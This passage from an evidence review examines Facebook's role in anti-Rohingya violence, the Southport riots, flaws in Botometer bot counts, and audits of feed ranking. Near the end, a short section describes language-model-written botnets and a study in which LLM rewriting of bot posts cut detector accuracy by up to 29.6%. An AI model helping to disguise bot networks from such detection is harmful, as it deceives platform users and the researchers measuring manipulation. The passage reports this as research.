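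Facebook had meanwhile hired the consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there, interviewed Facebook employees and reviewed company documents. In its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR wrote that people had used Facebook to incite violence and that "posts have been linked to offline violence", but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". One person told BSR, "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." BSR advised Facebook to study how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which suggests that the company had not yet done this or had not shown BSR the results.

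Critics thought BSR had been too lenient on Facebook, its client. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that BSR did not consider whether the harm was directly linked to Facebook's products, a looser form of involvement than causing or contributing to it. Amnesty cites other critics who complained that BSR had not examined the feed algorithm.

Facebook published the assessment and admitted failing to stop other people's misuse of its platform. Writing for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) said BSR had found "we weren't doing enough" before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and added, "We agree that we can and should do more." Facebook did not concede that its ranking had promoted the hatred.

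Amnesty made that charge in 2022, concluding that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 10 Rohingya activists and refugees and 12 other people, including former Meta employees. They also studied internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to the US Congress in 2021. The UN mission had seen none of those documents. One of its three members, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty that the mission had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked.

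### Did the algorithms amplify the hatred?

Amnesty argues mainly that Facebook's software gave hateful posts a larger audience and that those posts helped bring about the violence. Its evidence for the first claim comes from several places and years.

| Evidence | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Activists concluded that anti-hate stickers were making hateful posts more popular | From 2014 | Myanmar |
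| An internal presentation attributed 64% of joins to extremist groups to Facebook's recommendations | 2016 | Focus on German political groups |
| An aid worker saw the most inflammatory posts and comments get the most prominence | 2017 | Myanmar |
| Employees wrote that engagement ranking helped hate speech to flourish | 2019 | Worldwide |
| Facebook found that over 70% of a Wirathu video's views came from its own recommendations | 2020 | Myanmar |

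The best evidence about the software in general is a memo that a Facebook employee wrote in December 2019. It describes experiments in which engineers removed the part of the ranking that predicted what users would pass on to others, and the company's measures of misinformation and hate improved. This was a controlled comparison, but the passages Amnesty quotes don't include the size of the improvement. The employee also wrote that "we don't know" what happens when a platform introduces virality where people already believe the worst about an ethnic minority.

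The finding about Wirathu's video is the most direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar. Most of the video's audience saw it because Facebook played it automatically after they finished another video, even though the company had supposedly banned Wirathu in 2018. But Facebook made the finding three years after the massacres, and it concerns video recommendations, which may have worked differently in 2017.

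For the years up to 2017, Amnesty relies on what people in Myanmar noticed. After deadly riots in 2014, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" for users to put on hateful posts. Activists came to believe that the algorithm was counting each sticker as a sign of interest and showing the post to more people. Engagement ranking would be expected to treat stickers this way, but the activists could not see the ranking scores. The digital rights researcher Victoire Rio found that pages she believed to belong to the military and Ma Ba Tha used clickbait headlines, asked for likes and shares, and tagged many accounts. Their operators evidently thought they could exploit the ranking.

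Together, these findings make it likely that Facebook's ranking increased the audience for anti-Rohingya posts before and during the violence, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. By the end of 2017, the official page of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had over 1.3 million followers, and a chronological feed would also have shown them his posts.

### Did the posts cause the violence?

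Investigators have traced some local attacks to particular messages. In July 2014 Wirathu shared a false claim that two Muslim tea-shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee, and wrote that "all Burmans must be ready". Two people died in the four days of rioting that followed. In September 2017 one chain message warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack, while another warned Muslims of a Buddhist one. Mobs then reportedly attacked Muslim homes and shops and a mosque in two towns in central Myanmar. These are the clearest examples of online rumours leading to violence, but the second is weak evidence that the feed algorithm contributed, because people forwarded the messages to one another on Facebook Messenger.

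The army's campaign in Rakhine was a different kind of violence. It was carried out under what the UN mission called "a single unified command", and its organisation indicated a plan. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had described the "Bengali problem", using a slur for the Rohingya, as an "unfinished job". Since he already had that aim, he did not need Facebook to persuade him, and his own forces were producing much of the propaganda.

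The posts may still have made soldiers more brutal, drawn in some of the Rakhine civilians who joined the attacks, or persuaded the public to tolerate the expulsion. Amnesty argues that they did all three, citing scholarship on how dehumanising language prepares people for atrocities, but its evidence from Myanmar is thinner. The day after the attacks of 25 August, an infantryman wrote on Facebook about "the danger of Muslim dogs". His post shows how he saw the Rohingya, but not where he learned that view. A Rohingya teacher told Amnesty that people's minds changed once religious leaders and the government began spreading hatred on Facebook. Rio points out that public opinion in 2017 overwhelmingly supported the army. She believes years of propaganda on Facebook helped to make the crackdown possible, but says it is difficult to tie events in northern Rakhine to particular posts.

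Violence also leads people to post, so timing alone doesn't settle whether posts contributed to it. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters. Interactions rose by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017, around the time of the armed group's attacks. The attacks would have given members a great deal to post about, whatever effect their posts then had.

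Amnesty's phrase "substantially contributed" also has a legal meaning. Under the human rights standards it applied, a company contributes to harm if it facilitates or encourages someone else's abuse, and its responsibility is greater if it could have foreseen the result. Activists had warned Facebook repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, some in person at its California headquarters. Amnesty could therefore be right about Meta's responsibility even if the army would have driven out just as many people without Facebook. Amnesty has much stronger evidence that Meta was negligent than that a different algorithm would have saved lives.

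Meta told Amnesty that it had made "significant" investments in Myanmar since 2017 but could not discuss the earlier period because of pending lawsuits. When Amnesty later sent Meta its main allegations, the company declined to respond.

### Older causes and missing comparisons

The persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook. The UN mission traced their exclusion from the nation to the 1960s and described decades of state-sponsored stigma that had left them effectively stateless. The authorities also restricted their movement and their access to schools and hospitals. Harvard Law School's *Combatting hate speech in Myanmar* describes work by 18 local organisations, which found that powerful interests had systematically promoted hate speech online and offline because they benefited from the divisions it caused.

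In 2012, when few people in Myanmar had internet access, crowds in Rakhine killed Muslims and destroyed thousands of homes. The International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, noted inflammatory posts but thought they were unlikely to have been decisive because so few people could see them. Large-scale attacks on the Rohingya therefore did not require Facebook. The comparison with 2017 is rough, and Facebook may still have made that year's much larger violence worse.

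A case study can show who wrote the posts, what the company knew and sometimes how a rumour reached a mob. To measure how much the posts added to the violence, a researcher must compare people or places exposed to them with similar ones that were less exposed. Amnesty cites a study of this kind from Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM broadcast hatred of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. The economist David Yanagizawa compared villages that could and could not receive the station, and found 65–77% more killings in those that could. Reception depended partly on the hills between a village and the transmitter, which had little to do with how the villagers felt about their neighbours.

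The Rwandan study is good evidence that propaganda can increase killing during a genocide. It cannot show what a feed algorithm adds, because everyone who tuned in heard the same programme. Amnesty has no equivalent study for Myanmar. Comparing districts there would be harder, since the army attacked northern Rakhine because the Rohingya lived there, regardless of how many of their neighbours used Facebook.

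Researchers also picked Myanmar because mass violence happened there, so studying it alone cannot show how often online hate of this kind leads to violence. People in many other countries took up Facebook quickly, with the same ranking system and few moderators who spoke their languages, and most of those countries saw no comparable atrocity.

### Hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar in 2026

Anti-Rohingya posts are still easy to find. Researchers monitored three platforms from August 2025 to July 2026 for Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). They counted only posts that a government would be justified in restricting, or obliged to restrict, under a definition based on international law, and found 612: 301 on Telegram, 232 on Facebook and 79 on TikTok. Of the Facebook posts, 57% targeted the Rohingya. Only 1% incited imminent physical harm,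 but the researchers reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the count.

They watched each Facebook post for a month to see whether it would disappear without their help, then reported those that remained and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| After one month of observation | 132 | 100 |
| After reports to Facebook | 3 | 97 |
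| After appeals | 13 | 84 |

Facebook rejected many of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The researchers suspect that Facebook's system automatically closed some cases at a deadline, but could not confirm this.

The early disappearance of 132 posts is an improvement on what activists described in 2017, but some users may have deleted their own posts. The researchers found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and tips from other groups, so the totals do not measure how common hate speech is or which platform has the most of it. They had also hoped to measure how far algorithms amplified hatred, but gave up because the platforms disclosed too little. The UN mission had complained of missing data eight years earlier.

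Meta has since relaxed its moderation. Its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, after Mark Zuckerberg announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes". Human Rights Myanmar could not tell whether the change had affected the posts it followed.

### The Southport riots

England's 2024 riots began with a false claim whose spread researchers could follow almost hour by hour. On 29 July, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, near Liverpool. Within hours, social media users were giving the attacker an invented name, "Ali Al-Shakati", and saying he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. The killer, Axel Rudakubana, was born in Cardiff to parents from Rwanda. Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but that evening a crowd attacked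 officers and a mosque in Southport. Rioting spread to other towns over the following week, and on 4 August a mob tried to set fire to a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham.

The platforms' software helped spread the name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, found that X listed it as a trending topic in the UK and that TikTok suggested it to people searching for news of Southport. This is more direct evidence of amplification than anyone has for Myanmar in 2017, because researchers saw the recommendations as they appeared. The academic Marc Owen Jones counted at least 27 million views on X, within about a day, for posts that stated or speculated that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner. Like Twitter's figure for Russian tweets in 2016, this total counts each time a post was displayed, so it can include the same person more than once.

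In its July 2025 report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that recommendation algorithms had amplified false and hateful messages after the murders and that viral falsehoods had helped to drive the riots. The committee blamed business models that reward engagement whether or not a post is true. It also found that Britain's Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if fully in force, because the Act does not deal with most legal misinformation.

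The MPs did not estimate how many people would have rioted without the false name. Some of the worst violence came after 1 August, when a judge allowed the press to identify Rudakubana and newspapers reported that he was British-born. Many rioters may not have heard or believed the correction. Others may already have been angry about immigration and cared little who the killer was. Separating these explanations would require comparing towns where people were more and less exposed to the claim, much as economists have done in studies of social media and hate crime.

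## Counting bots and tracing what they spread

Prosecutors could read the Internet Research Agency's emails, but academic researchers usually saw only what an account did in public. They therefore wrote software to estimate from an account's behaviour whether a program was running it. Many of the best-known figures for political bots come from one such detector, Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It had handled over a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues described it in *BotOrNot* (2016).

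Because most Twitter accounts belong to people, even a fairly accurate bot detector can flag more people than bots. This problem affects almost every number in the field.

### How a detector scores an account

Botometer learns from accounts that someone has already labelled. Several of its builders explain the method in Yang, Varol and colleagues' *Social Bots* (2023):

1. Researchers collect accounts labelled as bots or as people.
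2. Software turns each account into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. They cover the profile, friends, network, timing, language and emotional tone. Examples are the account's age, the gaps between its tweets and how many adjectives it uses.
3. A training program builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, that separate the labelled bots from the labelled people.
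4. Each tree then classifies a new account. The fraction of trees that classify it as a bot is its score, which runs from 0 to 1 (later versions display it as 0 to 5).
5. The researcher chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and counts every account above it as a bot.

Many users took a score of 0.6 to mean a 60% chance that the account was a bot, but it means only that 60% of the trees classified it that way. Version 3 added a true probability, using Bayes' rule:

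P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) ÷ P(score)

P(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots, which the user has to know or assume before looking at any score. Botometer's builders set it at 15%, the top of their 2017 estimate of 9–15%. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object that this estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer whose results nobody had checked by hand.

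The training labels are also uncertain. The largest group of "bots" consists of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the researchers who collected them never claimed they were automated.

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Early versions of Botometer scored between 0.90 and 0.94, but on accounts similar to those in the training data. When Botometer's developers trained classifiers on one collection of accounts and tested them on another, many did much worse, and a few fell below 0.5. Version 4, released in 2020, has a separate classifier for each known type of bot. This helps with unfamiliar accounts, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they remain a problem.

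### When most flagged accounts are people

Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss an election and 5% of them are bots. A detector correctly classifies 90% of the bots and 90% of the people.

| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 bots | 4,500 | 500 |
| 95,000 people | 9,500 | 85,500 |

Only 32% of the 14,000 flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who counts every flagged account as a bot will report that bots make up 14% of all accounts, nearly three times the true share. If there were no bots, the same method would still label 10% of accounts as bots.

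Someone who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the correct share of bots. But the calculation needs the detector's error rates for the accounts under study, which researchers seldom know. If the detector wrongly flagged 14% of the people in this debate, it would flag 14% of accounts even if none were bots.

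In *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer's third version on accounts that should have been easy to classify: American and German politicians, bots that mostly identified themselves as bots, and a set that Botometer's builders had labelled. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months and weighted the results to represent a population with 15% bots. At a strict threshold of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were people, and the detector still missed about 80% of the bots. With German politicians as the human accounts, 76% of those flagged were people. More than a quarter of the newly collected bots crossed the threshold at least once during the three months, so a study's bot count could depend on the day researchers ran the software.

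Gallwitz and Kreil found that in April 2018 Botometer flagged 47% of US Congress members on Twitter as bots. A year later it flagged 0.4% of them, perhaps because its builders had added their accounts to the training data as examples of humans. It still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, and it classified 61% of the bots in one public collection as human.

The choice of threshold can also change the estimate. In a study of Germany's 2017 election, Keller and Klinger reported that bots made up 9.9% of the political parties' Twitter followers. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 and got 51.8% with the same threshold and 67% with the more common threshold of 0.5. They found no sign of an influx of bots. Many of the flagged followers had tweeted only once or had stopped tweeting months or years before.

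Gallwitz and Kreil then inspected a sample of these followers by hand, along with flagged accounts from a study of vaccine tweets whose researchers had shared their data. They also cite two other teams that checked flagged accounts themselves.

| Accounts | Flagged accounts checked | Found to be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Users tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
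| Users tweeting about masks during Covid-19 | 29 | 0 |
| Users tweeting about Covid-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |

That makes six automated accounts out of 327. The five in the vaccine sample included a job-listings feed and a bot that retweeted posts about green energy. The people Botometer had flagged as bots included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization.

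Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that Botometer studies have investigated only false positives, and say they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. The first claim is well supported for the samples they checked, but the second goes too far. Eleven of the vaccine accounts had disappeared before they could examine them, and Twitter deletes bots when it catches them. Missing accounts also affect newer work that relies on Botometer. In *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026), the software could not score over a quarter of the accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation because they were suspended or no longer existed. Mueller's investigators also identified the Russian agency's automated network without Botometer. Political bots existed, but Botometer counts are a poor guide to how many.

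Botometer's builders have answered some of the criticism. They suggested that some of the German politicians might really have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the software had wrongly flagged and found only one possible case, a woman who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter. The builders also released version 4, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree performs better overall. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to label some accounts from their own data, try several thresholds, and preferably compare the full distribution of scores between two groups instead of counting bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject the last suggestion because, in their tests, groups with identical shares of bots produced differently shaped distributions.

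Checking a random sample by hand is the best remedy either side proposes. Few of the famous studies published such a check in enough detail for others to repeat it.

### Three studies of what bots posted

The most quoted figure comes from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016). They collected 20.7 million tweets about the election from 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016, and estimated that 400,000 bots had sent about 19% of the tweets.

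Twitter limited how much data Bessi and Ferrara could request, so they tested only the 50,000 most active of the 2.8 million accounts. An early version of Botometer flagged 7,183 of them, or about 14%. The flagged accounts had sent 2.3 million of the tested group's 12.6 million tweets. Those 2.3 million tweets made up about 11% of the whole collection. The rest of the 19% estimate comes from applying the proportions found among the busiest 2% of users to the other 98%. There is no good reason to expect an account that tweeted about the election twice to be as likely to be a bot as one that tweeted hundreds of times.

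*Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) also overstates the estimate, crediting Bessi and Ferrara with finding around 19 million bots, almost seven times the number of accounts in their data.

In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) studied 13.6 million tweets, posted between May 2016 and March 2017, that linked to articles from 120 low-credibility sources. In a random sample of accounts that had shared such links, Botometer flagged 6% as likely bots, and those accounts had sent 31% of the tweets. Among the 961 most active sharers, it flagged 33%.

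The sample contained 915 accounts, so the 31% rests on about 55 flagged ones, and a few very busy accounts could have changed it substantially. Some of the flagged accounts may also have belonged to people who tweeted obsessively, as the team that studied masks found for many of the users Botometer had flagged. Shao and colleagues reply that bot scores in their data did not rise with an account's activity, and that their conclusions held at other thresholds. Either way, a small number of accounts sent a large share of the links, even if many of those accounts were not bots.

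The team also found that the flagged accounts were most common in the first seconds after an article appeared and tended to mention users with large followings. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false story about millions of illegal votes. People retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people.

Shao and colleagues conclude that bots helped articles go viral. But their evidence on timing comes from the 1,000 most viral articles, so it cannot show whether articles that failed to spread had just as much early help from bots. They also found that, across articles, human sharing rose faster than bot sharing. This could happen if bots prompted humans to share, but also if a sensational headline attracted both.

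They then simulated removing accounts from a retweet network of 227,363 accounts. Removing the accounts most likely to be bots first sharply reduced the spread of low-credibility articles, but removing the most influential accounts, few of which looked like bots, reduced it more. The simulation assumes that people who lost one source of a story would not have found it elsewhere, so it gives a plausible upper limit on what removing bots could achieve.

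*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) analysed about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 users about Catalonia's independence referendum of 1 October 2017, which Spanish police tried to stop by force. It classified nearly a third of the users as bots and attributed 23.6% of the posts and 38.8% of the replies to them.

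They used their own detector, which needed only ten details from an account's profile. In tests, it caught 99% of bots but also wrongly flagged 12% of people as bots. If those rates held for the Catalan data, the correction above would lower a count of 33% to about 24%. They checked random samples but did not report a separate error rate for these users.

Most of the bots were on the edge of the network and targeted well-connected people. Among supporters of independence they passed on mostly negative posts, and some hashtags, including one that translates as "they are beasts", came only from bots. But the bots' messages matched the emotional tone of what people in each camp were already sending one another. When the researchers read 2,413 tweets, they found that the bots had mainly promoted news headlines from prominent accounts. On a day of police violence, many of those headlines would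 have been grim anyway. The bots probably increased the number of angry posts in some feeds. Stella and colleagues write that bots were "exacerbating social conflict online", but they did not measure whether anyone became angrier.

De Domenico later returned to the Catalan referendum in a study that also covered France's yellow-vest protests. In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) found that bots drew more attention than ordinary human accounts but much less than verified ones, which at the time belonged mostly to news outlets, politicians and other public figures. González-Bailón said in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think* that the results cast doubt on bots' ability to dominate the flow of information in tense political moments. She left open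 whether bots were better at hijacking hashtags or manipulating ranked feeds.

*Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an apparent shift by the 2020 US election from state-sponsored campaigns to domestic distortion, much of it in tight clusters of conservative users.

### False news with the bots removed

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral removed bots from their data to see whether the gap in spread between true and false stories would close, as it should if bots were the main reason that falsehoods spread. They used stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false, and traced about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets that each start from one original post) on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. About 3 million people took part in these cascades.

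False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. They also reached the same number of people about six times as fast and travelled through longer chains. In its summary of the results, *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) reports that the top 1% of false cascades reached more than 1,000 people, while true ones rarely did.

The researchers then used Botometer to remove likely bots. The gap remained, because the bots had sped up true and false stories by roughly the same amount. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people were the main reason false news spread further. Botometer makes errors, so they must have removed some people and left some bots in. But the remaining bots could explain the result only if they favoured false stories far more than the detected bots did. Shao and colleagues also object that the analysis covered only stories that fact-checkers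 had picked, and that it did not consider bots that reshare links first posted by people. Both objections are fair. Fact-checkers choose stories that are already attracting attention, so the findings may not apply to typical true and false news.

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander re-examined the data. They suspected that false cascades had longer chains and spread faster only because they were larger. When they compared false cascades with true ones of the same size, most of the differences in shape disappeared.

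In a simple model, a false story can produce larger cascades and longer chains of shares than a true one just because people are more likely to pass it on. If each share leads, on average, to *R* further shares, where *R* is below 1, the average cascade contains 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) posts. A true story with an *R* of 0.5 has an average cascade of 2 posts. A false story that people are 70% more likely to pass on has an *R* of 0.85 and an average cascade of 6.7 posts.

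The main finding survives the reanalysis, since false stories still produced larger cascades. But how they travelled no longer needs a special explanation, such as an unusual kind of network or a coordinated push. Some finer differences may remain. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) held cascade size constant and still found that false rumours drew relatively more retweets than true ones as they moved further from the original post.

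### Turning tweets into votes

Claims that bots decided the Brexit referendum have mostly relied on counts of suspicious accounts. Bastos and Mercea, in *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News* (2019), identified 13,493 accounts that tweeted about the June 2016 vote and vanished soon afterwards. The timing is suspicious, though real people also delete accounts and change usernames. These accounts were good at quickly producing small and medium-sized cascades, and they mostly spread slanted material from other users rather than fabrications.

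In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021), Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera estimated that bots could account for about 1.76 percentage points of the Leave vote and 3.23 points of Donald Trump's vote in 2016. They first measured how much people's tweeting increased after bots tweeted, and used this to estimate what the balance of human tweets would have been without bots. They then converted the difference into votes, using the relationship between tweets and votes across different places.

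Leave won 51.9% of the vote. Subtracting 1.76 points gives 50.1%, so even on this estimate the bots did not change the result. The American figure would matter much more, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, and losing all three would have cost him the presidency.

Both figures assume that the accounts were bots and that their tweets caused the human tweets that followed. The authors identified bots using rules of thumb about behaviour. Yang and colleagues say such rules are easy to apply but don't capture the variety of bots well. The authors also found that people reacted to bots within an hour or two but, as with MacronLeaks, the bots may have reacted faster than people to the same events.

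The conversion into votes is the weakest step, because places with more Trump or Leave supporters produce more of both tweets and votes for that side, even if the tweets persuade nobody. Suppose nobody in two towns ever changes their mind. In one, 60% of people support Leave and 60% of the tweets do too; in the other, both figures are 40%. Each extra point of Leave tweets therefore goes with an extra point of Leave votes. If bots then prompted Leave supporters in both towns to tweet more, raising Leave's share of the tweets by five points, the method would predict five more points of Leave votes, although no votes had changed.

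The size of the American estimate is another reason for doubt. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter in 2016. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and bots affected only them, bots would have had to win Trump the votes of about 16 in every 100 Twitter-using voters. That share could be smaller if users persuaded friends or if journalists picked up the bots' stories, but the study did not trace either route. The estimate is best read as the effect bots would have had if tweets produced votes at the rate the regional pattern suggests, which the study does not establish. Researchers who surveyed people exposed to the Russian accounts could test for changes in attitudes more directly.

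### X after its sale, and bots that use language models

In April 2022, while bidding for Twitter, Elon Musk promised to "defeat the spam bots". He completed the purchase that October. In *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), Hickey and colleagues examined posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. They found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase, and that likes on hateful posts had doubled. The number of inauthentic accounts had not fallen and may have risen.

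The rise in hate speech began shortly before the sale, and Hickey and colleagues say they cannot attribute it to any particular policy at X. Finding both trends on the same platform also does not show that inauthentic accounts were posting the hate. The rise in likes suggests that more people were seeing hateful posts, though X could also have shown the posts repeatedly to the same users. The company ended free access to its data in 2023, which makes it hard for outsiders to continue these measurements.

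Language models have since weakened one of the detectors' main sources of evidence, the text of posts. The bots of 2016 often gave themselves away by repeating text or writing awkwardly. Yang and Menczer, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. They found the network because its operators had failed to filter out posts in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI language model. Software designed to recognise machine-written text could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones. More careful operators would have removed these posts, so we can infer little from this discovery about how many such networks exist.

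Language models can also help detect bots. In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Feng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 labelled accounts and beat the best existing detectors by up to 9.1%. But when they used language models to rewrite the bots' posts and adjust whom the bots followed, existing detectors' performance fell by up to 29.6%.

Researchers can also look for groups of accounts that post the same links, or act at the same moments, more often than chance would explain, instead of judging each account separately. This kind of coordination can be detected even when the posts are well written. It isn't proof of automation, since activists and fans also organise to post together. Gallwitz and Kreil report that some accounts in Botometer's training data were labelled "bot" because their owners had joined "follow trains", in which political supporters agree to follow one another.

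## Audits of what ranking algorithms show people

Bot counts cover what accounts post and share, but not what platforms show their users. To measure that, researchers audit a ranked feed by comparing what it shows with what people would have seen under another rule, usually chronological order. If the ranked feed shows a type of post more often, the algorithm has amplified it.

| Method | Comparison | What it misses |
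|---|---|---|
| Held-out group | Users whom the company randomly keeps on an unranked feed, against users with the ranked one | Only the company can run it, and unranked users still see posts that ranked users have shared |
| Test accounts | Automated accounts to which researchers give different viewing histories | How real people search, subscribe and choose |
| Browser extension | Posts in volunteers' feeds, against posts from the accounts they follow | Phone apps, and people who would not volunteer |
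| Published code | The same posts scored under different formulas | The trained models and user data, which companies keep private |

### Politicians on Twitter

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it randomly kept 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, which a journal published the next year, compared this group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted a tweet as seen once half of it had stayed on the screen for half a second, and calculated:

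amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

A result of 0% means that ranking made no difference to a party's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it.

The team applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six countries, the increase was larger for the main right-wing party than for the main left-wing one. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain, where it rose by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

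Individual politicians' amplification had no significant link to their party. Amplification can still differ between parties because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, all four reach separate groups of 100 people, and ranking doubles each politician's audience to 200. If one party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, the party's reach is still 200 and its amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians still reach separate groups, its reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%.

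The study does not support the idea that ranking favours political extremes. Parties such as Germany's AfD and Die Linke generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. The results for American news were less clear because they depended on which ratings of outlets' bias were used. With one set, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets gained slightly more than left-wing ones. With another, left-wing outlets gained least.

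Huszár and colleagues think they probably underestimated the algorithm's effect, because people on the chronological feed saw retweets by people on the ranked one. They could not explain why the right gained more, though parties use Twitter differently. They did not check whether the tweets were false or hostile.

*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) used test accounts with no political preference and found no strong or consistent bias in Twitter's feed. What an account saw depended much more on the politics of its early connections. This result doesn't rule out bias in how the feed ranks legislators' posts, since legislators write only a small part of the political material on Twitter.

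### Anger and hostility in the ranked feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, examined the tone of tweets. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in a mixed order.

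| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

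Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet these users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, so the ranking was not simply showing them the ones they would have chosen.

Choosing the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see reduced the hostility, but almost entirely by removing attacks on that person's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked, so a platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might do better.

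The participants were paid online workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they reported their feelings immediately after each tweet. The audit is good evidence that ranking put angrier tweets in people's feeds in early 2023, but much weaker evidence that it made anyone more hostile the following week.

A French audit from the same months, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), found a similar pattern in the feeds of 463 volunteers recruited through newspapers, radio and online advertising. Among tweets from accounts the volunteers followed, those containing insults, threats or obscenities were 49% more common in the ranked feed than in everything those accounts had posted. But only 2.2% of the posted tweets contained any, so the ranked feed showed about one extra toxic tweet in every hundred.

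The ranking also gave the accounts with the fewest followers about twice their proportional share of the feed. This may stop celebrities from crowding out everyone else, but Bouchaud and colleagues point out that someone running many small fake accounts could exploit it. They did not look for such accounts.

Neither audit measured whether the tweets were true. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) looked at tweets with low-credibility content and found that the highly toxic ones had more reach, with amplification 9.9 percentage points above the baseline in one dataset and 15.2 in another. Because the study was observational, it cannot fully separate the algorithm's effect from users' eagerness to share angry posts.

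### How X's formula could help low-credibility sources

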